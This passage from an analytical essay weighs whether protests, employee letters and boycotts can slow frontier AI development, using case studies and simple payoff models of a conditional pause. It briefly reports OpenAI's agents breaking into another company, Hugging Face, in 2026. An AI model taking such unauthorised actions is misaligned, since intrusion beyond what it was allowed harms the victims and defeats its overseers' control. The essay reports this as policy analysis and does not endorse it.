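| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16, up from 7 a year earlier | $64 billion |
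| January to September 2026 | Heatmap News | Cancelled after sustained opposition | Not given | At least $260 billion |

Data Center Watch's figures include delayed projects, which may still go ahead, so cancellations are a stricter measure. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap puts about $130 billion of its total in those same three months, twice Relae's figure. It thinks even this is an undercount, because developers disclose planned investment for only about 60% of projects. It also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Heatmap and Data Center Watch both sell information about local opposition, so they have some incentive to make it look serious.

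Opponents of data centres have organised quickly. The number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March (Fortune, 2026), though a later count in Tom's Hardware was only slightly higher, at 843. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoriums. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, and in July New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more.

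The data center industry is still growing fast. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), an analysis of satellite images, found that developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September. That was 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-busiest month on record. About 58 gigawatts are under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating. Companies announce far more than they build, so some of the cancelled projects would never have been built anyway.

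The larger effect may come later. After November's elections, nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and those states account for 41% of planned US capacity. Most of the pledges concern projects that haven't started construction.

#### Why is a planning vote easier to win than a limit on training?

Developers need permission to build in most cases, so a local council can usually stop a project by refusing it. The people who would live with the noise can attend the vote in large numbers, and council members need their support at the next election. Most of the benefits go to people elsewhere. A refusal also gives local voters what they wanted immediately, whether or not other towns do the same.

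Training is different in all these ways. A company may train whatever it likes unless lawmakers pass a new law. The feared harm would fall on everybody, so no particular group of voters has more reason to turn up. A country that stops alone gets only part of the benefit, because companies elsewhere can carry on. Checking compliance would also be much harder than seeing whether a building has gone up.

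Local victories are easier to win partly because they achieve less. A developer who loses in New Jersey can build in West Virginia, where work began in October on a 720-megawatt project for Anthropic. If many states refuse at once, developers will have fewer places to build, and training could slow down or move abroad. But politicians can also satisfy many opponents without slowing anything. In July, a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. The bill would address one of the main complaints without changing the AI in the data centres.

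### Harrison's estimates and advice

Harrison estimates, as a percentage, how much protests mattered in each of his cases. He gives 30 to 50% for Europe's GM moratorium, 10 to 30% for Germany's nuclear exit, 40 to 70% for specific British emissions policies in 2019, after Extinction Rebellion's protests, and only 1 to 10% for the stricter international rules on CFCs.

Harrison defines the 30 to 50% as the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them, so it is a range of percentage points. It isn't the chance that a protest works or the share of the moratorium that protesters caused. If Europe had a 30% chance of a moratorium without protests and a 70% chance with them, protests added 40 percentage points.

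Harrison's original definition subtracted the probability without protests from 100%. A reader pointed out that this treats the outcome as certain once people protest. If the moratorium had a 60% chance without protests and an 80% chance with them, the old method would give 40 points instead of the correct 20. Harrison corrected the definition in response, but any estimate he made under the old one and didn't revise would be too high.

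The numbers are also one person's judgement. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case except GM crops, and he warns that he may have missed important history. He discloses that he had taken part in several AI protests. His ranking of the cases is probably more useful than the ranges.

*Go Mobilize* advises AI protesters to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives taking a risk on everyone's behalf without asking. This advice is based on the GM campaign and research into social movements, and messages about AI weren't tested. The paper suggests working with artists, whose copyright lawsuits could make training harder, and says alliances with critics of algorithmic discrimination would probably be more difficult. It opposes sabotaging chip production but leaves open whether to disrupt big AI conferences, because that could alienate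 safety researchers inside the companies.

Harrison also thinks protesters should build organisations before a "trigger event", a shocking and widely reported incident that makes people want to act. In 2023 he thought AI protesters hadn't yet benefited from one. The attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026 fit this description fairly well, and PauseAI's recruitment jumped after both. No ban or treaty has followed, but it is too early to say that these events changed nothing, since Europe's first national GM bans came the year after the BSE announcement.

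Harrison was pessimistic mainly because campaigners for a pause had no party in power on their side. A reader of his other study argued that AI also has much richer defenders than any of these technologies had, and that governments see it as vital to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that the fossil fuel, nuclear and biotech industries had a lot to lose too, and that companies don't always spend as much on lobbying as they could. American biotech companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and he doubted that AI companies were spending at that rate.

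That comparison is now out of date. Harrison put Anthropic's value at around $5 billion in 2023. When its shares began trading in November 2026, IBTimes UK put it at $1.7 trillion, about 36 times Harrison's inflation-adjusted figure for Monsanto in the late 1990s. The objection is now much stronger than when the reader made it, at least for national laws. Money seems to have less influence on a council when its voters fill the meeting.

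### The campaigns nobody remembers

A list of famous victories makes campaigning look more effective than it is, because people write about the campaigns that won and forget most of those that lost. Suppose 100 campaigns try to stop a technology and 10 succeed. If historians cover all 10 victories and only 10 of the 90 defeats, readers will think that half of such campaigns win, rather than one in ten.

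Harrison's cases have this problem by design, because he looked for examples in which protest might have worked. Christians for Impact's *Social Activism* cites a Social Change Lab report as finding that most protest movements have little success, but a small percentage achieve a lot. An AI campaigner could accept this and still think the small chance is worth taking, but shouldn't expect the GM campaign's result.

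The bias can also run the other way. A reader suggested to Harrison that people overlook some victories because the defeated technology later looks as if it would have failed anyway. The Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, may be an example. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against it before the US Senate cut its funding in 1971. But it also had severe technical problems and rising costs, so it's hard to know how much the groups mattered.

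To learn why some campaigns succeeded, we need to compare them with campaigns that failed. Even if every successful campaign had allies in government, that would be weak evidence that the allies mattered unless the failed campaigns lacked them. The most useful evidence therefore comes from places where people fought the same technology and lost, such as the United States for GM crops and France for nuclear power.

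### How AI compares on the five features

| Feature | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear power in Germany | Killer robots | US data centres | Frontier AI training now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | None from GM crops, but BSE had frightened people | Yes, at Fukushima | Some, though it is often unclear how much humans controlled an attack | Yes: bills, noise, water | Some, mainly the security incidents of 2026 |
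| Substitute | Ordinary crops | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | Weapons under human control | Another site | Existing and narrower AI, but nothing for those who want a more capable general model |
| Open decision point | Supermarkets and national governments | Elections and courts | Treaty talks, where one state can block | Planning votes | Almost none |
| Allies in government | Yes, including Green parties | Yes, the Greens | Most states, but not the main military powers | Councils and some governors, in both parties | Some legislators |
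| Rivals abroad | Minor concern | Minor concern | Major obstacle | Minor for a town, larger for the country | Major obstacle |
| Result | No new approvals for several years | Full exit in 2023 | No binding treaty | Many local refusals, national growth continues | No limit |

Visible harm helps a campaign, but the failures suggest it isn't enough. The Fukushima accident was as visible to French voters as to German ones, yet only Germany went on to close all its nuclear plants. Allies in government and decisions still open to influence seem to distinguish successful campaigns from failed ones better than visible harm does, although with so few cases this could be a coincidence.

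Foreign rivals are a serious obstacle to slowing a technology, but not a decisive one. During the Cold War, the Nuclear Freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Millions of Americans signed its petitions. Ronald Reagan, who had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, changed his tone and later signed an arms control treaty with Moscow. Harrison estimates that the protests added 20 to 40 percentage points to the chance of Reagan's shift, but only 5 to 15 to the chance of the treaties that followed.

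AI campaigners' biggest weakness is that they have no decision point where they can challenge a project. They could try to create one by asking for a law that requires a licence for large training runs and lets the public object before a company gets one. To pass that law, they would need many more allies in government than they have now.

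## Can outside pressure make a company change what it builds?

Campaigners who want to stop frontier training have no licensing process to object to, so they have to pressure the developers themselves. Companies and public bodies have given way over AI before, though usually about a single product or contract. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compared 43 disputes to find out what led the targets to give way.

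### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues took their cases from a public database of AI incidents, news reports and two earlier academic studies. From 87 candidates, they kept those in which identifiable people acted to press a specific demand on an identifiable target. They left out manifestos and academic critiques, and stopped looking when new cases no longer added anything to their categories. The 43 cases they kept include opposition to an algorithm that lowered British pupils' exam grades in 2020 and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Two involve existential-risk advocates: the 2023 pause letter and Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic.

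The organisations under pressure responded in six main ways, often using several at once.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at an eating disorder charity accused a user of making up complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it |
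| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the British exam algorithm "robust" and "dependable" |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or late | Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace that formula and still hadn't fully done so by 2026 |

Anthropic did none of these things while Reichstadter fasted. Pi and colleagues code both its response and the outcome as "symbolic or no", and note that nobody reported dialogue with the company. They code the pause letter the same way. If an organisation doesn't argue with its critics, it probably doesn't feel that they can force it to do anything.

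Five factors seemed to decide how a dispute turned out:

- whether the harm had already happened and people could trace it to somebody
- whether the people complaining formed a coalition and got noticed
- whether giving way was cheap, for instance because an alternative was available
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a decision
- how campaigners framed the problem

Having a lot of one factor doesn't make up for lacking another. In December 2020, Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that left frontline staff out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Junior doctors protested, and the hospital dropped the algorithm within days. The harm was immediate, everyone knew whose algorithm it was, and the hospital could easily allocate the doses by hand.

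The pause letter got at least as much publicity as the Stanford protest, but Pi and colleagues think two things held it back. The harm it warned of lay in the future, so people disagreed about whether it was real and felt less urgency. Its demand also went against the commercial direction of the whole industry. They found the same two obstacles in a campaign against facial recognition on São Paulo's metro. They suggest that in such cases campaigners may get further by first collecting evidence and winning procedural rights than by demanding that a system stop.

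The letter faced both obstacles, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Later events suggest that the commercial obstacle is larger. The harm became much less hypothetical in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI and Anthropic paused the work they thought risky, but neither accepted a lasting limit on training more capable models.

The 43 cases can't show how often pressure works, because Pi and colleagues chose disputes that had attracted publicity, and one of the two earlier studies they drew on was specifically about algorithms that institutions had abandoned. They code only six cases as ending in a symbolic outcome or none, which makes campaigning look very effective. The study is more useful for comparing cases with each other.

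### Google gives up one military contract and keeps another

Google provides the best comparison, because its employees opposed two government contracts and won only once.

In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to Pi and colleagues. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives 3,000 for April, so the petition may still have been growing. Several people resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract expire in 2019 and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. In October, it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

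In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers have signed letters or demonstrated against it, saying the technology helps a military occupation. The companies say the contract isn't for military work, and they have kept it.

Google could leave Maven by not renewing the contract, but leaving Nimbus would mean breaking one. The Nimbus contract bars the companies from cutting off particular government bodies or stopping the service because of a boycott. A customer who has seen a supplier give in to its staff can write the next contract to stop that from happening again.

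The Maven victory was also temporary. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge on weapons, Google removed it from its principles, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. Maven itself had continued with other contractors, including Palantir. The employees had changed what Google did, but they had much less effect on whether the Pentagon got AI to analyse its footage. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage that begins after a company gives in. Campaigners who want chief executives to promise a pause would need to plan for enforcement too.

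### What does a protest cost a company?

Protesters can hurt a company financially without persuading its managers. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against American corporations that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. When a protest occurred, the company's share price was typically 0.4% to 1% lower than the wider market's movement would have predicted.

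At Anthropic's $1.7 trillion valuation, a fall of that size would be about $7 billion to $17 billion, but shares in a technology company can easily move by 1% on an ordinary day. People also tend to protest when a company has done something newsworthy, and the news itself may have lowered the price.

The effect may be smaller at AI companies. King and Soule found that protests did more damage when they got more coverage and were about labor or consumer issues, and less when the media had already written a lot about the company, presumably because investors had other information to go on. Journalists already write about the main AI developers constantly, and extinction risk isn't a consumer issue.

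Protest can also influence arguments inside a company. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) examined how the German movement against genetic engineering affected six drug firms in the 1980s. The firms didn't all react the same way. Protest made investments in biotechnology look less certain and threatened executives' standing. It also weakened the managers arguing for the technology, so its effect depended on who held power in each firm and how committed they were.

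In 1984 Hoechst, one of the big German firms, applied to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria in Frankfurt. Local opponents objected, and in 1989 a court halted the project because Germany had no law covering such facilities. The opponents delayed production by well over a decade, until 1998, but an American company, Eli Lilly, had been selling the same kind of insulin since 1982. As with nuclear power, the opponents could delay the project because the company needed a permit.

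### When is a promise to pause worth anything?

Stop the AI Race demands that companies promise a conditional pause. Whether that promise would change anything depends on what a company would do once its rival had stopped.

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can pause or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome looks to each company, counting profit, safety and reputation together. A's number comes first.

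| Each prefers a joint pause | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here, a company does better by pausing if its rival pauses (4 rather than 3), perhaps because it thinks an extra lead isn't worth the danger. If the rival races, the company does better by racing too (2 rather than 0). Both companies could therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other to pause, even though each would prefer that both paused. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

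A public promise can help in this situation by changing what each company expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pausing is better if *p* is more than two-thirds. If B's promise raises A's estimate of *p* from 50% to 80%, A should switch from racing to pausing.

Now change one number, so that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3.

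| Each prefers to race alone | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies still prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p* to A, which is more than the 4*p* it gets from pausing, whatever the probability *p* that B pauses. So A will race even if it is certain that B will keep its promise. B can work this out, so A's promise shouldn't reassure it.

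Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the real companies in the second situation, because everyone may be safer slowing down together but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That reason fits both tables, since pausing alone is the worst outcome in each. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether a company would keep training if it were sure that everyone else had stopped. Public statements don't settle this. In both tables a company gains if its rival pauses, so even a company that planned to cheat would say it favoured a joint pause.

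For the same reason, a promise may not be enough even when both companies prefer a joint pause. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is secretly in the second situation, A can put the chance of B pausing at 60% at most, so A will race. A joint pause is harder to reach with more companies. If A has four rivals and each is 90% likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below what A needs.

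#### What verification adds

Verification lets a company base its decision on what its rivals are doing instead of what they say. That may be all it needs in the first situation, but in the second, verification works only if the companies can respond to cheating.

Suppose a pause is meant to last a year, payoffs build up evenly, and A resumes racing as soon as it catches B cheating. If B cheats from the first day and A takes three months to notice, B races alone for three months and against A for nine. Its average payoff is 2.75, less than the 4 it would have got by keeping to the pause. B gains by cheating from the start only if it can hide the cheating for more than eight months.

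If everyone knows when the pause will end, B can cheat in the last three months, when A won't find out in time to respond. A pause with no fixed end date, or with penalties that apply after it ends, avoids this. Racing alone may also be worth much more than 5, because with recursive self-improvement a few months' lead could be decisive. If racing alone were worth 12, three months of undetected cheating would give B an average of 4.5, and B would cheat. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner when AI can improve itself faster.

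Protesters could in principle change the payoffs. If a company kept racing after its rivals had stopped, and public anger lowered its payoff by 2 points, the payoff for racing alone would fall from 5 to 3 and the second table would become the first. A public promise might make this easier, because breaking it would give people something specific to be angry about. But the anger would have to hurt the company more than its lead helped it, which would be hard for a few hundred marchers to achieve.

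### Can employees do what protesters can't?

Employees have leverage that street protesters lack, because a developer needs them to build its models. Belfield quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that there "aren't enough researchers to go around", so individual researchers have a lot of power. Belfield attributes the activists' successes up to 2019 to this scarcity and to a shared culture. For example, after 20,000 Google workers walked out over sexual harassment in November 2018, the company stopped forcing full-time staff to take complaints to private arbitration.

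Researchers have also pressured employers other than their own. In April 2018, 50 of them said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared it was helping an arms company build autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

Belfield expected this bargaining power to last for the next few years, but AI may be weakening it. Axios reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by June 2026. A threat to resign is less effective if the employer can automate some of the work, although the most senior researchers are probably still very hard to replace.

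#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest recent action by staff is "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement that employees of frontier AI developers published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. Of these, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved the same day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By the next day, the total had passed 1,200.

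The letter says that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI progress deliberately, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signatories want the option of a pause later, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

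The letter also had support from company leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's statement of support, which said only that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it. The Maven petition asked Google to give something up, whereas a company could endorse this letter without changing its plans. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names.

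The letter is still useful to anyone who wants a conditional pause. The signatories say that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone, and they ask for help with verification, which the companies would need to trust each other. Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, thought it striking that people from such bitter rivals had agreed.

Neither Axios nor Nolan quotes a signatory or organiser who credits protest for the letter, though Stop the AI Race had marched past three of these companies' offices on 11 July, 17 days before it. Both connect the letter with what AI systems had done, above all OpenAI's disclosure a week before the letter that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to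 slow the race.

People rarely mention every influence on them, so this silence doesn't prove that protest played no part. Axios also says that sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres campaigned for a slowdown before people inside the companies took up the idea. The staff now want the tools for something close to the verifiable pause that the 2023 letter proposed. Outsiders may have kept the idea under discussion until insiders had a reason to want it. That would be a real contribution, though more of the credit would go to the people who wrote the first letter than to the marchers.

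### Can customers do it?

QuitGPT's boycott of ChatGPT is the biggest attempt so far to pressure an AI company through its customers. QuitGPT wants to punish OpenAI for its links with Donald Trump and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and to make other chief executives "think twice" about such links, aims that have little to do with extinction.

The boycott grew around the time of a dispute over military AI. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of American citizens. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to refuse too. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if none of the companies knew where the others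 stood. In terms of the first payoff table, the staff were trying to raise each company's estimate of how likely the other was to hold out.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, then partly backed down. On 3 March, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was adding explicit prohibitions on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that Altman had called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

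This is probably the clearest recent case of a frontier AI developer changing course under outside pressure, and it fits the pattern Pi and colleagues describe. The complaint concerned a specific contract, everyone knew who was responsible, and OpenAI could satisfy much of the complaint by changing some clauses. Employees, customers and the press all objected within a few days, so it's hard to say how much the boycott contributed. OpenAI changed the terms on which it sells its models, but it didn't change which models it trains.

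#### What the usage figures show

*Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post about the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman's argument for the boycott, says that over 1.2 million people had joined QuitGPT by the campaign's own count, which includes people who only shared it on social media. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been about 0.13% of the 900 million people who OpenAI said were using it each week in February. If they had all been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $288 million a year in revenue, about 2% of the $14 billion that Bregman says it was already on course to lose in 2026.

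ChatGPT's share of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States fell from 45.3% in January 2026 to 38.1% in April, according to the May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), but the decline had begun much earlier. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes that its share was 69.1% in January 2025 and that the drop over the following year came before any organised boycott. That drop averaged about 2.0 points a month, compared with 2.4 between January and April 2026. At the earlier rate, ChatGPT would have had about 39.3% in April, so the boycott explains at most a little over one percentage point of the fall, unless the decline would otherwise have slowed.

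Claude's growth is harder to attribute to an existing trend. The April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's share of daily users rose from roughly 4% in February to 10% in March, and it reached 13.1% in April. Some of that was surely due to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which was widely reported and may have attracted people who had never heard of QuitGPT. ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8% in March, so the boycott didn't stop new people from trying it.

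Claude's gains partly reversed on another measure, its share of clicks from chatbots to other websites. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Statcounter showing that Claude's share more than doubled in March to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April. ChatGPT has since passed 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in The American Bazaar. Its market share fell below 50% mainly because its rivals were growing faster in a growing market.

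A boycott gives a company a reason to behave better than its competitors on something customers can compare, such as the terms of a military contract. It is much less suited to getting companies to stop training more capable models, because customers who want that have no frontier developer to switch to. Most people who left ChatGPT have probably gone to Claude or Gemini, and their subscriptions now help pay for Anthropic's or Google's next model.

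## Could protest against AI companies make the risk worse?

Some people who share the protesters' fears worry that protest, like a boycott, could backfire by speeding up the development of dangerous AI or using up money and goodwill that could have prevented it.

### Would a slowdown put less careful developers in front?

The companies most likely to listen to protesters are probably the ones that care most about safety. If marchers persuaded only Anthropic to stop training, the lead would pass to companies that had ignored the protests. The same could happen between countries. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that Donald Trump has warned that regulating AI could cost the United States its lead over China, as have Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, and David Sacks, who used to be the White House's AI czar.

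Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a fuller case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thinks governments are much more likely to adopt a pause covering only some Western countries than the pause in every capable country that campaigners want, because each country gains so much by staying out or cheating. The researchers who care least about safety would then work for labs elsewhere, and other governments would try to attract them. As those countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to end the pause in a hurry.

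A hurried end to a pause would be dangerous because of a "hardware overhang". If a pause covers training but not chips, the chips keep improving, and developers can suddenly train much stronger models when the pause ends. Belrose assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. Over ten years, that would give developers 16 times as much computing power for the same money. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability, which leave people little time to notice a fault and fix it. She also expects a pause to hold back alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, because researchers need to test their ideas on strong models.

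Most protesters can reply that they aren't asking for a pause in only some countries. Stop the AI Race wants a conditional pause, and PauseAI says it would never ask for a unilateral one. The objection applies more to the hunger strikers who told Anthropic to stop, and to Stop AI's demand that the US government shut down the companies building artificial general intelligence. But campaigners can't control how politicians respond to pressure. A government facing angry crowds might well impose a national pause, because it wouldn't need other countries to agree.

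Parts of Belrose's argument are weaker now than in 2023. She wrote that a pause would leave researchers with models like GPT-4, which she thought companies could already align fairly well. A pause today would leave them with the systems that attacked Hugging Face in July, so they would have plenty to study. She also thought progress would be gradual without a pause. If AI systems take over AI research, the jump she fears could happen anyway, and a ban on recursive self-improvement would be an attempt to prevent it. The size of the overhang also depends on how long a pause lasts. At her rate of improvement, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed would have given developers only about 15% more computing power per dollar, and a one-year pause about 32%.

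Belrose opposes even a global pause, because she thinks a world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. How strong it would need to be depends on how easily developers could hide training. Currently, frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, very few companies can make them, and satellites can see the data centres, though not what runs inside. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Andrea Miotti proposes inspections and sanctions like those used against nuclear proliferation, which fall far short of world government.

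However, a commenter on *Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism* quotes PauseAI's own proposal as saying that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less. Preventing that would mean monitoring many people's computers. Inspectors could probably verify a pause of a few years once the tools exist, but Belrose's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts.

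#### Does raising the alarm speed up the race?

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that warning people about superintelligence also advertises it. DeepMind's founder met its first investor, Peter Thiel, at an event run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the subject, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects governments to react similarly. He thinks that if campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will start a military programme rather than stop development.

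This argument applies to any protest about extinction, however modest its demand. But a march mostly reaches people who can't build AI themselves, unlike the investors and engineers who were the early converts. Governments and companies also already know that AI is powerful. The Pentagon, for example, was arguing with Anthropic over military uses in February 2026. Another march therefore probably adds very little to the race.

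### Could protest turn AI safety into a party cause?

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so it needs support from both parties. If one party adopted a slowdown as its cause, the other might oppose it almost automatically. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that this happened to climate change in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid it "at all costs".

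Advocates can cause this problem without mentioning AI. *You're an AI Expert Not an Influencer* warns that if an advocate takes sides on an unrelated partisan issue, the AI industry can use this to dismiss the advocate and everyone else who warns about AI. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* adds that people who say they see an emergency but keep commenting on housing policy make that emergency look like an ordinary political cause.

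American voters don't seem to have divided this way yet. In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters, and majorities across the parties wanted stricter AI rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, it surveyed 2,702 voters, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz, who works for the firm, reports that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but that more Republicans wanted it than opposed it.

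Republican support may have fallen from a majority to less than half between the two surveys, or Swartz may have described similar results differently. He gives no percentages by party. The polls also don't show how firm these opinions are. Voters who accept the trade-off when a pollster describes it may change their minds once their party's leaders campaign against it, especially since most of those surveyed in 2025 also wanted to keep America's lead in AI.

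Climate policy shows how quickly an issue can become partisan. In 2008, both main presidential candidates supported a cap on carbon emissions. Two years later, a bill to create one died in the Senate with almost no Republican support.

A large climate campaign in Britain in the same period shows that mass campaigns don't have to split the parties. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005 and got around 200,000 people to write to their members of parliament. The Climate Change Act became law in 2008 with nearly unanimous support, according to lgonza (2026) in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. That consensus didn't last, as some Conservative MPs began organising against net zero policies in 2021.

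The actions of party leaders and companies probably matter more than protests. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That much money is likely to make AI an election issue even without protests.

Staying out of party politics also has a drawback. The Tea Party rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting Republicans to vote, and AI campaigners who refuse to favour a party can't easily do the same. They may still be right to refuse, because a treaty has to stay in force after the government that signed it leaves office.

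Protesters can limit the risk of polarisation by choosing targets and slogans carefully, so the risk doesn't justify avoiding protest altogether. QuitGPT's attacks on OpenAI for its links with Trump will appeal mostly to his opponents. At the November rally, protesters asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty, which gave Trump's supporters much less reason to object.

### Do small or strange protests embarrass the insiders?

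Many people who worry about AI work quietly inside companies, governments and think tanks, and they need others to take them seriously. *Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism* argues that PauseAI makes this harder. According to the post, the public increasingly associates activists with damaging artworks, blocking roads and lying. PauseAI does none of these things, but it looks like groups that do, so people may trust its arguments less. The post offers no data to support this.

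*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially on the first attempt. If people first hear about AI extinction risk from "those crazy fringe protestors", a better argument later may fail. The post also says that protests are supposed to show people how many others agree with them, which a tiny crowd can't do.

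In the post's simple model of how protests grow, each person joins only after seeing enough others take part. Suppose 40 people will march whatever anyone else does, another 30 will join after seeing a march of 40, and another 80 after seeing a march of 70. Successive marches will have 40, 70 and 150 people. But if the second group won't join until they see 50 people, every march will have 40. The post concludes that campaigners should inform the public before trying to start this kind of growth.

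In early 2025, someone who appears to be an organiser said in the comments that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at roughly 25 to 40. The marches of March and July 2026 were several times larger, so protests that have stopped growing can start growing again. The small protests may not have contributed much to this growth, since a different group organised the larger ones and AI was in the news far more by then.

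PauseAI's main defence of small protests is that a movement has to exist before an incident makes people look for one. Commenters on the same post disagreed about this. One recalled that protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart were large almost from the start, but another replied that southern Germany already had a long history of environmental protest.

The people who joined PauseAI after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic fit the group's defence fairly well. But an organisation can have a website and volunteers to welcome people without holding marches, so the defence is a better argument for building an organisation than for any particular protest.

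#### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the writer Anton Leicht worries more about how politicians read public opinion. That summer, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill, after opposition led by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Leicht thinks the opposition worked because the public anger looked genuine. If AI safety funders had already been building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have called the anger manufactured. He also expects opponents to blame researchers for a movement's worst moments, especially if the same donors fund both.

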